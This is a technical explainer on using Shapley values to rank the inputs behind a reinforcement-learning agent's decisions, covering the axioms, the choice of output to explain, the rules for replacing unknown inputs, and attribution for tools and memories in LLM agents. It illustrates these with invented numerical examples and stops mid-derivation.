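# Using Shapley values to rank the inputs behind a learned agent's decision, and the limits of the ranking

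## What a Shapley value says about an agent's decision

The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, is a rule for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Since around 2010, machine learning researchers have used it to explain the outputs of trained models, treating a model's inputs as the players and its output as the result. The method also applies to an agent that has learned to act, such as a driving controller. It assigns a number to each thing the agent observes, and ordering these numbers by size ranks the inputs behind a decision.

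Agents of this kind are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sets out the usual terms. At each step the agent observes a state, which consists of separate inputs called state features, such as a speed or a sensor reading. The agent's policy is the function it has learned from states to actions. A deterministic policy returns one action for each state, while a stochastic policy returns a probability for every available action. When the policy is a large neural network, nobody can tell from its parameters why the agent chose an action. Training algorithms don't provide reasons either, including the widely used Deep Q-Networks and Proximal Policy Optimisation (*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

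Engineers, auditors and operators have different reasons to want the inputs ranked. An engineer debugging a controller wants to know whether it brakes because of the obstacle or because of something that tended to appear with obstacles during training. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, describe such shortcuts as a general tendency of machine learning. An auditor has to meet regulators' demands for explanations, and they cite the "right to explanation" in Europe's General Data Protection Regulation as one example. An operator has the more immediate need to decide whether to trust the agent. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, ask whether a person who cannot understand an agent's decisions should entrust it with a nuclear fusion reactor. It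 is less clear how much explanations help these people, since only 55 of the 238 works on explaining reinforcement-learning agents that Saulières counted included a user study.

### The formula

A cooperative game has a set of players and a characteristic function, usually written *v*, which assigns a number to every group of players. For an agent, the players are its inputs. A coalition *C* is a subset of the inputs treated as known while the rest are treated as unknown, and *v(C)* is the agent's resulting output, such as its probability of braking. The function gives the agent's actual output when all the inputs are known and a baseline when none are.

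When input *i* joins coalition *C*, the output changes by *v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)*. Chen and colleagues explain the idea with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work: an employee's contribution on a given day is the profit with that person present minus the profit without. The contribution varies with who else is there, so the Shapley value takes a weighted average over every coalition that *i* could join. With *F* for the full set of *n* inputs:

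$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\bigr]$$

The weights look arbitrary until one imagines the inputs becoming known one at a time, in some order. There are *n*! possible orders. In |*C*|! (*n* − |*C*| − 1)! of them, the members of *C* come before *i* and everything else comes after. The weight is therefore the fraction of orders in which *i* finds exactly the coalition *C* already in place, and the same value can be written as a plain average over orders:

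$$\phi_i(v)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{O}\bigl[v(P_i(O)\cup\{i\})-v(P_i(O))\bigr]$$

Here *O* runs over all the orders, and *P<sub>i</sub>(O)* is the set of inputs that precede *i* in *O*. This second form is close to Lloyd Shapley's own description of the value, in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

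Shapley values can be far out of proportion to size. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament of 100 members in which party A has 49 seats, party B has 49 and party C has 2. A vote needs a simple majority, so any two parties can pass it but none can alone. If the parties join one at a time, the second to join always turns a failing vote into a passing one. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and the party with 2 seats has as much voting power as either party with 49. Similarly, a sensor that reads 400 does not get more credit for an agent's decision than one that reads 0.4 just because its reading is larger. The credit depends only on how the agent's output changes when the reading becomes known.

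### A braking decision worked through

Take a vehicle that, in one particular state, brakes with probability 0.85. It has three inputs: the obstacle is close (O), the road is wet (W) and the battery is low (B). The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that the characteristic function gives these braking probabilities, with the low battery always subtracting 0.05:

| Other known inputs | Battery unknown | Battery known |
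|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| O | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| W | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| O and W | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Three inputs can become known in six orders. Each row below shows one order and how much the probability changes when each input becomes known, from the baseline of 0.20 to the final 0.85.

| Order | O | W | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| O, W, B | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| O, B, W | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
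| W, O, B | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| W, B, O | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| B, O, W | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| B, W, O | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.55 | 0.15 | −0.05 |

The coalition form gives the same answer. For O, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 each for {W} and {B}, and 1/3 for {W, B}. The weighted sum is 0.50/3 + 0.60/6 + 0.50/6 + 0.60/3 = 0.55. The three Shapley values add up to 0.65, the difference between 0.20 and 0.85.

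The obstacle reading's Shapley value of 0.55 is an average over situations in which different inputs are already known, not the drop in braking probability if the analyst withheld the reading. Withholding it while the other two inputs stay known lowers the probability from 0.85 to 0.25, a drop of 0.60. Supplying it when nothing else is known raises the probability by 0.50. The Shapley value lies between these figures because the obstacle matters more once the road is known to be wet, and the average includes situations with and without that knowledge. The battery's negative value means that learning of the low charge made braking slightly less likely. None of the three values describes a mechanism inside the network, and Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values reveal neither causes nor the agent's internal reasoning.

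### One decision or many

The obstacle's score of 0.55 is local, meaning that it applies to one decision in one state. Local scores can reveal things that are hard to see from the action alone. Beechey and colleagues trained an agent on a four-by-four version of the puzzle game Minesweeper, with two hidden mines and one input for each of the 16 squares. They then computed the scores for two successive moves. Many squares helped to locate the first mine, but only the number on one opened square settled where the second one was. That square had the highest score in both moves. The rules of Minesweeper let a reader check this result by hand, which is rarely possible with a driving controller.

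A global score averages local scores over many decisions and describes the policy's general behavior. Saulières reports that researchers compute Shapley values for every state in one or many episodes and plot the results.

Averaging local scores across states can hide an input's importance, because positive and negative scores cancel. Beechey and colleagues describe a vehicle that navigates by road signs, each showing a direction and a distance. It turns right at a sign reading "right, 10 miles" and left at the next, which reads "left, 2 miles", and it visits the two junctions equally often. For the action of turning right, the direction has a score of +0.25 at the first junction and −0.25 at the second. The average is zero, even though the direction alone identifies the correct turn at both junctions. Beechey and colleagues prove that every input averages to zero under every policy, provided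 that the characteristic function averages the policy over the states the agent visits that match the known inputs. Averaged over all visited states, the output with some inputs known equals the output with none known, so the gains and losses from each further input cancel. An analyst who wants a global ranking must therefore ignore whether each score is positive or negative and average only its size, or average over a narrower set of states.

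### Four axioms

Game theorists have proposed other ways to divide a result. The usual argument for Shapley's is that it alone satisfies four conditions, which Beechey and colleagues restate for action probabilities.

Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output with all inputs known and with none known. In the braking example, that difference is 0.65. The remaining 0.20 of the output is the baseline, which is not attributed to any input.

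Linearity requires that if an agent follows one policy with probability α and another the rest of the time, each input's score is the average of its scores under the two policies, weighted by their probabilities. If the braking vehicle follows its policy half the time and a policy that never brakes the other half, the obstacle's score falls from 0.55 to 0.275.

Symmetry requires two inputs to get the same score if they make the same difference to every coalition that contains neither of them, as the three parties in the parliament do. Nullity requires an input to get a score of zero if it never changes the output, whichever other inputs are known.

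*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) uses the standard argument to show that these conditions leave only one answer. The argument starts with a simple game that assigns 1 to any coalition containing every member of some group, and 0 to all others. Nullity gives players outside the group 0, symmetry gives the members equal shares, and efficiency makes those shares add up to 1, so each member gets 1 divided by the size of the group. Any other game is a constant plus a weighted sum of these simple games, so linearity determines its division too. The braking game, for example, is a constant 0.20, plus 0.50 for any coalition containing O, 0.10 for any containing W, −0.05 for any containing B, and another 0.10 for any containing both O and W. That last 0.10 is the extra readiness to brake for a close obstacle on a wet road. O and W split it evenly, so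 O gets 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55 and W gets 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15.

All four conditions are needed. Equal division, which would give each braking input about 0.217, satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry. But if a fourth input that never affected braking were added, equal division would give it a quarter of the credit, which violates nullity. Beechey and colleagues are therefore wrong to remark in passing that nullity follows from the other three conditions. The error does not affect their uniqueness results, which list all four.

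More seriously, the axioms may not capture what people mean by importance, and linearity looks like the weakest of the four in this respect. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that linearity suits models that add up their inputs, where a large coefficient on a suitably scaled input does signal importance, but is much harder to justify for other models. One of its examples is a model that multiplies together independent inputs that each average zero. The average output is zero unless every input is known, so the inputs always share the credit equally. With readings of 10 and 0.1 the output is 1, and each input gets 0.5, as it would with readings of 1 and 1. An equal split may be right, since the product needs both inputs, but the axioms alone don't establish that it is the division an engineer wanted.

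### From voting power to learned agents

Shapley introduced the value in 1953, and Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes how it later became a central concept in cooperative game theory, with applications to economic and political models. Statisticians afterwards used it to divide credit among the variables in a regression, which required retraining the regression on every subset of variables. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko removed the need for retraining in work published from about 2010. Their method keeps the trained model unchanged, replaces missing inputs with samples from the training data, and samples orders of the inputs instead of going through them all.

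Most people now use a version called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) observed that six existing methods all explain an output as a baseline plus one number for each input present. They showed that only Shapley values take this form and meet three requirements. The baseline and the numbers must add up to the output, an absent input must get zero, and an input's number must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much to every coalition as before. Their software package made the method easy to run on almost any model.

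The earliest application to reinforcement learning in the review by Beechey and colleagues dates from 2019, when Rizzo and colleagues attributed the action probabilities of a stochastic policy to its inputs. Many later papers ran the SHAP package on one particular controller, and Beechey and colleagues complain that these papers often left unclear whether they were explaining the agent's action, the reward it went on to collect, or a forecast of that reward. Their conference paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), was by their account the first mathematical study of the question. Work since then has turned to larger problems, where the number of coalitions doubles with every added input.

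### What uniqueness leaves open

The uniqueness proof takes the characteristic function as given. This causes no problem for a parliament, because the voting rules determine which coalitions win. A trained policy has no such rules. It accepts only complete states and, as *ReShap* (2026) notes, is generally undefined when some inputs are missing. Chen and colleagues write that "Machine learning models are not coalitional games by default." Someone therefore has to decide what "unknown" means before computing the 0.70 for a close obstacle with everything else unknown, because the vehicle's software doesn't contain that figure.

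The theorems for machine-learning models include this condition, but users of the scores can easily miss it. Lundberg and Lee claim uniqueness "for a given simplified input mapping", meaning a fixed way of switching inputs on and off. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves its version for a given model and a given mapping of this kind. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists a fixed characteristic function among the theorem's assumptions and adds that the choice of function has its own consequences. One model can thus have several sets of Shapley values for the same decision, each unique within its own game, as *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) argues.

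The ranking can depend on what we assume the agent would do with fewer inputs, as the road-sign vehicle shows. At the first junction, it always turns right when it sees both the direction and the distance. Beechey and colleagues consider two assumptions about what it would do with less. If it follows the direction when visible and otherwise picks a turn at random, the direction gets 0.5 and the distance gets 0. If either reading alone is enough for it to turn right, and it guesses only when it has neither, each input gets 0.25. The observed action is the same and all four axioms hold in both cases, but only the first ranks the direction above the distance.

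The analyst also chooses which output the Shapley values divide among the inputs. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compared explanations of a single model's probability, log-odds and yes-or-no decision. They found that the explanations could differ in the sign of an input's contribution and in which input mattered most.

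## Choosing which output of the agent to explain

Kumar and Chandran compared three outputs of one model. A reinforcement-learning agent has more outputs to explain, because it acts repeatedly and its actions have consequences. Someone who asks why a vehicle braked may be asking about the probability of braking, the raw score that the network converts into that probability, or the braking force if force varies continuously. They may also be asking about the preference for braking over swerving, the reward that the vehicle went on to collect, or the vehicle's estimate of that reward. Each is a number that can change as inputs become known, so each has its own characteristic function and Shapley values.

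### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Beechey and colleagues divide what can be explained about an agent into behaviour, outcomes and predictions. Behaviour is how the agent acts, outcomes are the measurable consequences of its actions, and predictions are estimates of those consequences, made by the agent or by an observer. For outcomes and predictions they use the return, which is the sum of all rewards from the present step onward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

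Let *s* be the state in question and *s<sub>C</sub>* the values of the known inputs. Write *p(s′ | s<sub>C</sub>)* for the share of its time that the agent spends in state *s′*, counting only states that match the known inputs. The characteristic function for behaviour averages the probability of action *a* over those states. The one for predictions averages the estimated return, written here as *R̂*:

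$$v_{\text{behaviour}}(C)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a)\qquad v_{\text{prediction}}(C)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s_C)\,\hat R(s')$$

Beechey and colleagues prove that no rule using only the known inputs approximates the full policy or the full estimate with a lower mean squared error than these averages do. An analyst could still fill in the unknown inputs differently.

Outcomes require the agent to act on what it knows:

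$$v_{\text{outcome}}(C)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,G\mid \text{start in } s,\ \text{follow } \pi_C\,]$$

Here *G* is the return. The policy *π<sub>C</sub>* uses the behaviour averages above whenever the agent is in state *s* and follows the original policy in every other state, so any change in the return comes from the inputs withheld from the agent in *s*.

In one example, an agent moves around a small grid and receives a reward of −1 for each move and 10 for reaching the goal. In one cell, the right move is east, and a move north leaves the agent where it is. When the agent knows both coordinates, its return is 6. When it knows neither, it moves east one time in seven, wastes six moves on average and gets a return of 0. The x-coordinate alone identifies the cell and gives a return of 6, while the y-coordinate alone gives 4. The Shapley values are therefore 4 for x and 2 for y. In a neighbouring cell,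 where the right move is north, the y-coordinate has a negative Shapley value because knowing it alone makes the wrong move more likely.

Beechey and colleagues use Tic-Tac-Toe to show the difference between prediction scores and outcome scores, which are easy to confuse. The agent plays X and has one input for each of the nine squares. Both the agent and its opponent play perfectly, so every game ends in a draw and the return is zero from every state. In the position they examine, the agent must take the bottom-centre square or lose. All nine prediction scores are zero, because the estimated return is zero whichever squares are known. The outcome scores are highest for the opponent's two marks, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block.

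An input that doesn't affect the agent's behavior can also receive a nonzero prediction score. In a grid from *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, north is the best move in every cell, so knowing its position cannot change what the agent does or the return it gets. The y-coordinate still has a prediction score of −0.5 in one of the starting cells, because knowing it lowers the estimated return from 8.5 to 8. Several earlier studies ran the SHAP package on an agent's estimate of its return. Their scores explain that estimate, and a reader who treats them as reasons for the action may dismiss an input that the agent needs.

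Even the sign of a score can depend on the target. Beechey and colleagues trained an agent on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with two-letter codes made of A's and B's. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place. This clue has a large positive score for the agent's next guess and for its return, because it narrows down the code. Its score for the agent's prediction is negative, because it leaves two possible codes, while a clue of zero would have left only one.

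Prediction scores can still be informative. In a game where the agent may re-roll either of two dice to reach a total of at least 10, a die has a negative prediction score exactly when the best policy re-rolls it. However, this result doesn't generalise to all games, and Tic-Tac-Toe is a counterexample.

The choice of target also affects global scores. Signed behaviour and prediction scores both average to zero over the states the agent visits. Outcome scores generally don't, but Beechey and colleagues leave open whether the average outcome score is useful.

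### Probabilities and raw scores

An analyst who decides to explain the agent's behaviour must still choose which number to explain. Many policy networks compute a raw score for each action, called a logit, and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. For example, a vehicle might choose between braking and accelerating based on two inputs, a close obstacle and a red light. The numbers are again invented, and unknown inputs take their values from a single reference state with no obstacle and a green light.

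| Known inputs | Brake score | Accelerate score | Probability of braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 0.12 |
| Obstacle | 1 | 2 | 0.27 |
| Red light | 0 | −1 | 0.73 |
| Both | 1 | −1 | 0.88 |

For the raw brake score, the obstacle has a Shapley value of 1 and the red light has 0. For the probability of braking, the obstacle has 0.15 and the red light has 0.61. The ranking reverses because the light's only effect is to lower the score for accelerating.

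The raw score of a single action is a worse choice, because its Shapley values can differ between networks that behave identically. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so another network could add 3 to both whenever the light is red and drive the same way. In that network, the Shapley values for the brake score would be 3 for the light and 1 for the obstacle. Explaining the difference between the two scores avoids this problem, since its Shapley values are 3 for the light and 1 for the obstacle in either network.

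Score differences can also change substantially when a probability is already close to 0 or 1. An input that raises the probability of braking from 0.99 to 0.999 gets almost no credit on the probability scale. On the scale of score differences it adds about 2.3, as much as an input that raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.91. Probabilities seem better for showing how often the agent would act differently, and score differences for showing how wide the margin was. In a Deep Q-Network, however, the raw score for an action is an estimate of the return, so explaining it means explaining a prediction.

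### Discrete and continuous actions

When an action is continuous, such as a steering angle, any exact value usually has a probability of zero. Many such policies draw the action from a normal distribution with a fixed spread. Beechey and colleagues explain the mean of that distribution, and their characteristic function averages the mean over the states that match the known inputs. The scores are then in the units of the action, such as degrees or newton-metres.

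The same average is meaningless for discrete actions, because it depends on how the actions are numbered. Suppose the software numbers left as 0, straight as 1 and right as 2, and the vehicle turns left in 40% of the states it visits, right in 40% and goes straight in 20%. The average is 1, the code for going straight. In a state where the vehicle goes straight, the output and the baseline are both 1, so the scores must add up to zero. If the programmer had numbered straight as 0, left as 1 and right as 2, the vehicle would drive the same way, but the baseline would be 1.2 and the scores in that state would add up to −1.2.

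Beechey and colleagues list seven earlier studies that used SHAP to explain the action returned by a deterministic policy. This approach is sound only for continuous actions. For discrete actions, the solution is to explain the probability of the action taken, which is 1 under a deterministic policy. In the steering example, the inputs' Shapley values then add up to 0.8 however the actions are numbered.

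Averaging a continuous action can also mislead. If a vehicle swerves 20 degrees to the left of half the obstacles it meets and 20 degrees to the right of the other half, its average angle is zero, which would take it straight into them. Angles are quantities, so they can validly be averaged, but the scores measure departures from an action the vehicle never takes.

### Why one input's scores cancel across actions

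The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1 for every coalition. When an input becomes known, whatever it adds to some actions it must take from others. The changes cancel for each coalition, so their weighted averages cancel as well. With *v<sub>a</sub>* for the characteristic function of action *a* and *w(C)* for the Shapley weights:

$$\sum_a\phi_i(v_a)=\sum_{C}w(C)\Bigl[\sum_a v_a(C\cup\{i\})-\sum_a v_a(C)\Bigr]=\sum_{C}w(C)\,[1-1]=0$$

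Beechey and colleagues give a case that shows this at work. An agent moves clockwise around a two-by-two grid and observes the number and the colour of its cell. In cell 3, which is green, it moves north. Cell 4 is also green, and there it moves west. The scores in cell 3 are:

| Input | North | East | South | West | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell number | 0.625 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.375 | 0 |
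| Colour | 0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |

Adding up an input's scores over all actions therefore does not measure its importance. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* that any rule satisfying the four axioms must treat each output separately. They extend the uniqueness proof for a single output. In that proof's simple games, each member of the group now gets an equal share of every output, so no credit can pass from one output to another.

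A controller that sets both steering and throttle has two rankings of its inputs, one for each output. An analyst who wants a single ranking must either give up one of the Shapley axioms or first combine the outputs into one number.

### Why this action and not that one

The output to explain can be the difference in estimated return between two actions. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, argue that existing Shapley methods can't explain why an agent prefers one action to another. Their counterfactual Shapley values credit each input with a share of the difference between the best action and an alternative. They compute this difference for each subset of inputs by training a new policy that observes only those inputs. A second version averages the difference over the alternative actions.

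Such a contrast doesn't need a new kind of Shapley value. When an input joins a coalition, the change in a difference equals the difference between the changes, so by linearity:

$$\phi_i(v_a-v_b)=\phi_i(v_a)-\phi_i(v_b)$$

In the two-by-two grid, we can answer the question by subtracting one column of the table from another. For north rather than west, the cell number gets 0.625 − (−0.375) = 1 and the colour gets 0, because green is equally compatible with both moves. For north rather than east, the cell number gets 0.75 and the colour gets 0.25.

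In the results that Shi and colleagues publish for a three-by-three grid, every contrast also equals the difference between two ordinary scores, to within rounding. But at least two of the ordinary scores look like copying errors, because they disagree with the values implied by the rest of the table for the same cell.

Moving right is best everywhere in this grid, and it changes only the agent's column. The three cells on the left edge all have a return of 9, yet the ordinary scores credit the row with 3.2, 4.3 and 5.5. In the bottom cell, the row outranks the column. A contrast between two actions removes whatever they have in common. In the middle cell on that edge, comparing a move right with staying put gives the row 0 and the column 2, as it should.

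Comparing a move right with a move up, from the same cell, gives the row a score of 1.1 and the column 0.9. The ranking has changed even though the agent, the state and the chosen action are the same. Shi and colleagues conclude that the column matters more, which is true of their averages over all the alternatives but not of every comparison. The ranking also reverses in one state of FrozenLake, a game of crossing ice without falling into holes, where the two coordinates score 0.77 and 1.21 against the next-best move but 2.75 and 2.64 against the worst. Anyone reporting a contrastive ranking therefore has to name the alternative move.

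In the Taxi experiment by Shi and colleagues, the ranking of the inputs depends on whether it uses the scores' signs or their absolute values. When the taxi has reached the destination and should drop off its passenger, the average contrast is 0.2 for the destination and −1.3 for the taxi's row. Shi and colleagues call the destination crucial because its score is the only positive one, but ranking by absolute value would put the row first. For a pendulum controller, they had to divide the continuous torque into 11 levels to get separate actions to compare.

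These experiments establish less than the paper claims, because Shi and colleagues judged the scores by whether they made sense to a reader and did not test them against the agent's behaviour. Retraining is another weakness because, as Beechey and colleagues argue, a policy trained on fewer inputs solves a different problem and may not resemble the original agent with those inputs missing. An analyst can avoid retraining by subtracting behaviour scores computed for the original policy, which addresses the same question for the agent that actually acted.

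### Tools and memories as players

The choice of output is different for agents built on large language models, because they produce text. Many of them also call external tools, such as a calculator or a stock-price service. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) treats these tools as the players. For each subset of tools, the method runs the agent on the same prompt and compares its response with the one it gave when all the tools were available. A separate model turns each response into a vector representing its meaning, and the characteristic function is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. A tool scores highly if removing it tends to make the response less similar to the one given with all the tools.

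This design avoids one difficulty of explaining a policy network, because the agent can run without its calculator and nobody has to guess what it would have done. Each subset of tools requires one run of the agent, so eight tools would require 256 runs per prompt. Horovicz used about 130, always including the eight that leave out a single tool.

The experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, with tools and queries from the API-Bank benchmark. Over three repetitions on nine prompts, the sets of scores had a mean cosine similarity of 0.945, and the expected tool always ranked first. When Horovicz added four irrelevant tools, the expected tool's score averaged 0.53, compared with 0.07 for the irrelevant ones. The expected tool ranked first for six of seven prompts. Removing the highest-scoring tool lowered the similarity to the full response by 0.67 on average, compared with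 0.05 for the lowest-scoring tool.

The removal result is weaker evidence than it appears. It measures the same similarity that the scores divide among the tools, and the algorithm already used the effect of removing each tool to compute those scores. The prompts were also few and easy, each with one obviously suitable tool. Horovicz acknowledges that the method doesn't measure how tools work together or the order in which the agent calls them.

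A more basic problem is that similarity to the full response doesn't measure correctness. If a faulty calculator returns a wrong total and the agent repeats it, removing the calculator changes the response, so the calculator gets a high score. That score correctly shows that the calculator shaped the answer, but it could badly mislead someone deciding which tools to keep.

Researchers studying language-model agents in 2026 have tried other outputs and players. *Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner* (2026) treats rules stored in an agent's memory as the players and uses a reward of one or zero for each attempt at a problem as the output. A rule that leads to wrong answers can then have a negative score, and the system uses the scores to decide which rules to retrieve later. *SkillShapley* (2026) treats the individual steps of a written procedure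 that the agent follows as the players. Each coalition is a new version of the procedure that the agent has to carry out, so the method reuses earlier results to limit the computation.

*MeClear* (2026), which also scores memories, gives a short proof that removing one item at a time isn't enough. Suppose two memories are harmful and redundant, so the output falls by Δ if either or both are present. Removing one changes nothing, because the other still lowers the output by Δ, so both would appear harmless in a test of single removals. When memories are added in random order, each of the two has an even chance of coming first and accounting for the full loss, so each has a Shapley value of −Δ/2.

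When several language-model agents work together, the agents themselves can be the players. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) represents their work as a graph of the pieces of content they produce and pass on, and takes the output from the weighted pieces at the end of the graph. Given the graph and the weights, the axioms allow only one division of credit. But the method relies on a language model's judgements, so a mistaken judgement can change the scores even when the Shapley calculation is exact.

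## Choosing what replaces an unknown input

A trained policy accepts only complete states. To calculate the braking probability when only the obstacle reading is known, an analyst must fill in values for the road and battery readings. The braking probabilities used so far come from the invented policy below and an assumption about how often the vehicle meets each condition.

| State | Battery normal | Battery low |
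|---|---|---|
| No close obstacle, dry road | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| No close obstacle, wet road | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Close obstacle, dry road | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Close obstacle, wet road | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Suppose that an obstacle is close in one sixth of the states the vehicle visits, the road is wet in one third and the battery is low in half, and that these conditions are independent. With a close obstacle, the vehicle brakes with an average probability of 0.60 on dry roads and 0.90 on wet ones. Dry roads are twice as common, so the average over both is 0.70, which is the value of the coalition that contains only the obstacle. The same kind of averaging gives the other seven values.

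### Baseline, marginal and conditional rules

Write *f(s)* for the output to explain in state *s*, and *U* for the unknown inputs. The simplest rule takes every unknown value from one fixed state *b*, called the baseline:

$$v_{\text{baseline}}(C)=f(s_C,\,b_U)$$

The resulting scores explain why the agent acts differently in *s* than it would in *b*. If *b* is a dry road with no close obstacle and a normal battery, the starting probability is 0.11. The obstacle then scores 0.63, the wet road 0.21 and the low battery −0.10. The battery's score is twice what it was before because the comparison is now with a battery that is certainly normal, rather than one with an even chance of being low.

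A neutral baseline is hard to find. Analysts often set every unknown input to zero, but a zero from a distance sensor means an obstacle is touching the bumper. Chen and colleagues show that the result can also depend on how the software codes its inputs. In one of their linear models, being male scores 0 if male is coded as 0 and −10 if it is coded as 1, although the model makes the same prediction either way. Using the average of each input avoids this problem in a linear model, but it can produce states that don't exist, because the average reading of a traffic light coded 0, 1 and 2 usually doesn't match any colour.

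The marginal rule uses many states instead of one. It draws a state *s′* from the reference set without regard to the known inputs, overwrites part of it with the known values and averages the outputs:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(C)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\,f(s_C,\,s'_U)$$

Here *p(s′)* is the weight of state *s′* in the reference set. The scores explain why the agent's output differs from its average over that set, by measuring how the output responds when the analyst changes the readings. This is why some researchers call the rule interventional. Chen and colleagues point out that the intervention changes the numbers that enter the model and not the things they represent, so changing the road reading to "wet" has no effect on the road itself.

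The conditional rule, already used for behaviour and predictions, averages the output over complete states that agree with the known inputs:

$$v_{\text{conditional}}(C)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s_C)\,f(s')$$

Its scores show how an observer's expectation of the agent's output changes as the observer learns each input.

When the inputs are independent, knowing some of them doesn't change the distribution of the rest, so the marginal and conditional rules give the same average. The braking scores of 0.55, 0.15 and −0.05 are therefore correct under either rule. The next section covers correlated inputs, for which the two rules give different averages.

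A method's name doesn't always identify the rule it follows. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule but suggested using the marginal rule in practice because conditional averages are harder to estimate. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* lists 15 methods based on Shapley values, which together use nine ways of removing inputs. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers both rules for explaining an agent's estimate of its return.

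### Retraining and placeholders

Retraining the agent on each subset of inputs would avoid inventing readings, but it would also replace the agent that made the decision with a collection of others. Suppose the original vehicle ignores the road reading because training ended before the vehicle learned to use it. A new policy trained on the road reading alone could learn to brake more often on wet roads, and the road reading would then get credit for a decision it did not affect.

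Beechey and colleagues also object to retraining because the original policy may have been poor, or may not have been learned from rewards. Retraining may fail to converge on any policy, since states that require different actions can look identical when some inputs are hidden.

Another option is to keep the original network and feed it a placeholder, such as −1 for an unknown distance. The network will return an action, but it wasn't trained to treat −1 as "unknown". Even a placeholder that the agent recognises may have the wrong meaning. In the Mastermind game described earlier, the parts of the board that the agent hasn't reached hold a special "empty" value. If an analyst used this value to hide an earlier guess, the agent would receive a board on which nobody had made that guess, rather than one on which the guess was unknown.

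Placeholders do work in a network trained on them. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* trains a second network to predict the policy's output from states in which out-of-range values mark the unknown inputs. Many complete states become the same input once these values are masked, so the network learns the policy's average output over those states, as the conditional rule requires. The policy still receives only complete states.

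A method from 2022 instead trained the agent with some inputs masked, but limited the number masked at once to keep training stable. Beechey and colleagues reply that some inputs become important only when many others are unknown, and the Shapley value has to include those cases. If the deployed agent was trained on every combination of masked inputs, its response to a placeholder is part of its real behaviour, and the objection is much weaker. Few existing controllers are likely to have been trained this way.

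### The states an agent visits

The marginal and conditional rules both need a reference set. For an image classifier, the training images are an obvious choice, and they stay the same whatever the classifier outputs. But an agent's actions affect what it observes next. A vehicle that keeps its distance encounters fewer close obstacles than one that tailgates, even if both brake with the same probability in any given state.

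The natural reference set is therefore the states the agent visits when it follows its own policy, weighted by how often it visits them. These weights form the policy's steady-state distribution, which Beechey and colleagues write as *p<sup>π</sup>(s)*, the probability that an agent following policy *π* is in state *s*, excluding states that end an episode.

In most applications, nobody can write this distribution down. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* samples from it by running the policy and recording the states the agent visits. Many training algorithms also keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience, and Beechey and colleagues suggest using one to learn the conditional distribution. But a buffer can include states that earlier versions of the policy visited. If the agent tailgated early in training, obstacles may be close far more often in its buffer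 than in the states it visits now.

The steady-state distribution is a sensible default, but it isn't neutral. If the agent rarely gets into emergencies, the distribution gives them very little weight, so the scores for an emergency decision mostly describe how it differs from routine driving, which may or may not be what an investigator wants to know. Leaving the distribution unstated is worse, and Beechey and colleagues criticize the 2019 study by Rizzo and colleagues for doing so.

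### The closest approximation to the full policy

Beechey and colleagues justify the conditional rule by the result mentioned earlier, that no other rule using only the known inputs comes closer to the full policy in mean squared error. If *g* stands for any function of the known inputs *S<sub>C</sub>* that tries to match the probability of action *a*, the result reads:

$$m(s_C)=\mathbb{E}[\pi(S,a)\mid S_C=s_C]=\arg\min_g\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\pi(S,a)-g(S_C))^2\bigr]$$

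The expectation is over the steady-state distribution. To see why the result holds, group together all the states that share the same known values. Within a group, *g* can give only one answer. The differences between the true probabilities and their average *m* cancel out, so the error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(\pi-g)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(\pi-m)^2]+\mathbb{E}[(m-g)^2]$$

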